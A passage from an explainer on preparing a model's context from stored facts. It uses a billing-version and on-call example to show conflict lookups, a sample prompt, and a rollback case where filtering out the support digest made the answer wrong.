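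| E6 | On-call engineer | Ana | Roster, Wed | Triggers a lookup |
| E7 | On-call engineer | Ben | Chat, Wed | Triggers a lookup |

E3 has no date, but its source links it to Monday's check. If the source were missing too, the software couldn't tell whether E3 was older than E4, so it would look up the version. The software leaves out E5 because nobody asked about staging. If the question had been whether 2.5 was ready for customers, the software would have included E5 with "staging" in its label.

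Ana and Ben have different sources and the same date, so the software queries the live schedule. If the schedule lists Ben, the final prompt is:

```
Facts relevant to the question:
- Billing version in production: 2.4
  (deploy log, checked Wed 11:20)
- Billing engineer on call: Ben
  (live schedule, checked Wed 16:00)

If any facts disagree, give each version and its source.

Question: Which version of billing is in production,
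and who is on call?
```

If the schedule is unavailable, the prompt lists both Ana and Ben with their sources, and its last instruction is to report the disagreement. The procedure adds one model call and one lookup. For seven short entries, the tokens saved don't justify that extra work, so the benefit has to come from fewer wrong answers.

### A rollback the procedure misses

Suppose that 2.4 starts charging some customers twice. At 15:00 an engineer restores 2.3 by hand, so the deploy log has no entry for the change. At 15:30 a support digest includes a note that customers have the old invoice layout back. When the question arrives at 16:00, E4 is still the newest entry about the production version and won't expire for more than an hour, so the final prompt lists 2.4 as the production version.

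Cleaning made the prompt worse in this case. The uncleaned prompt would have included the support digest, from which a strong model might have inferred the rollback. The procedure left the digest out because its subject was invoices, and the clean label on E4 gives the model no reason to doubt the answer. The six-hour expiry allowed up to a 5% chance that the version had changed without a new entry, as happened here.

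A recorded link between the invoice layout and the production version would have triggered a lookup. Setting the expiry to zero would also have worked, because the assistant would then query the production system every time someone asks. Checking every time is sensible when a wrong version could send an engineer to the wrong code during an outage. Some facts, such as whether a user can cycle to work this week, have no system to query, so the assistant can only infer the change from other entries or ask the user.
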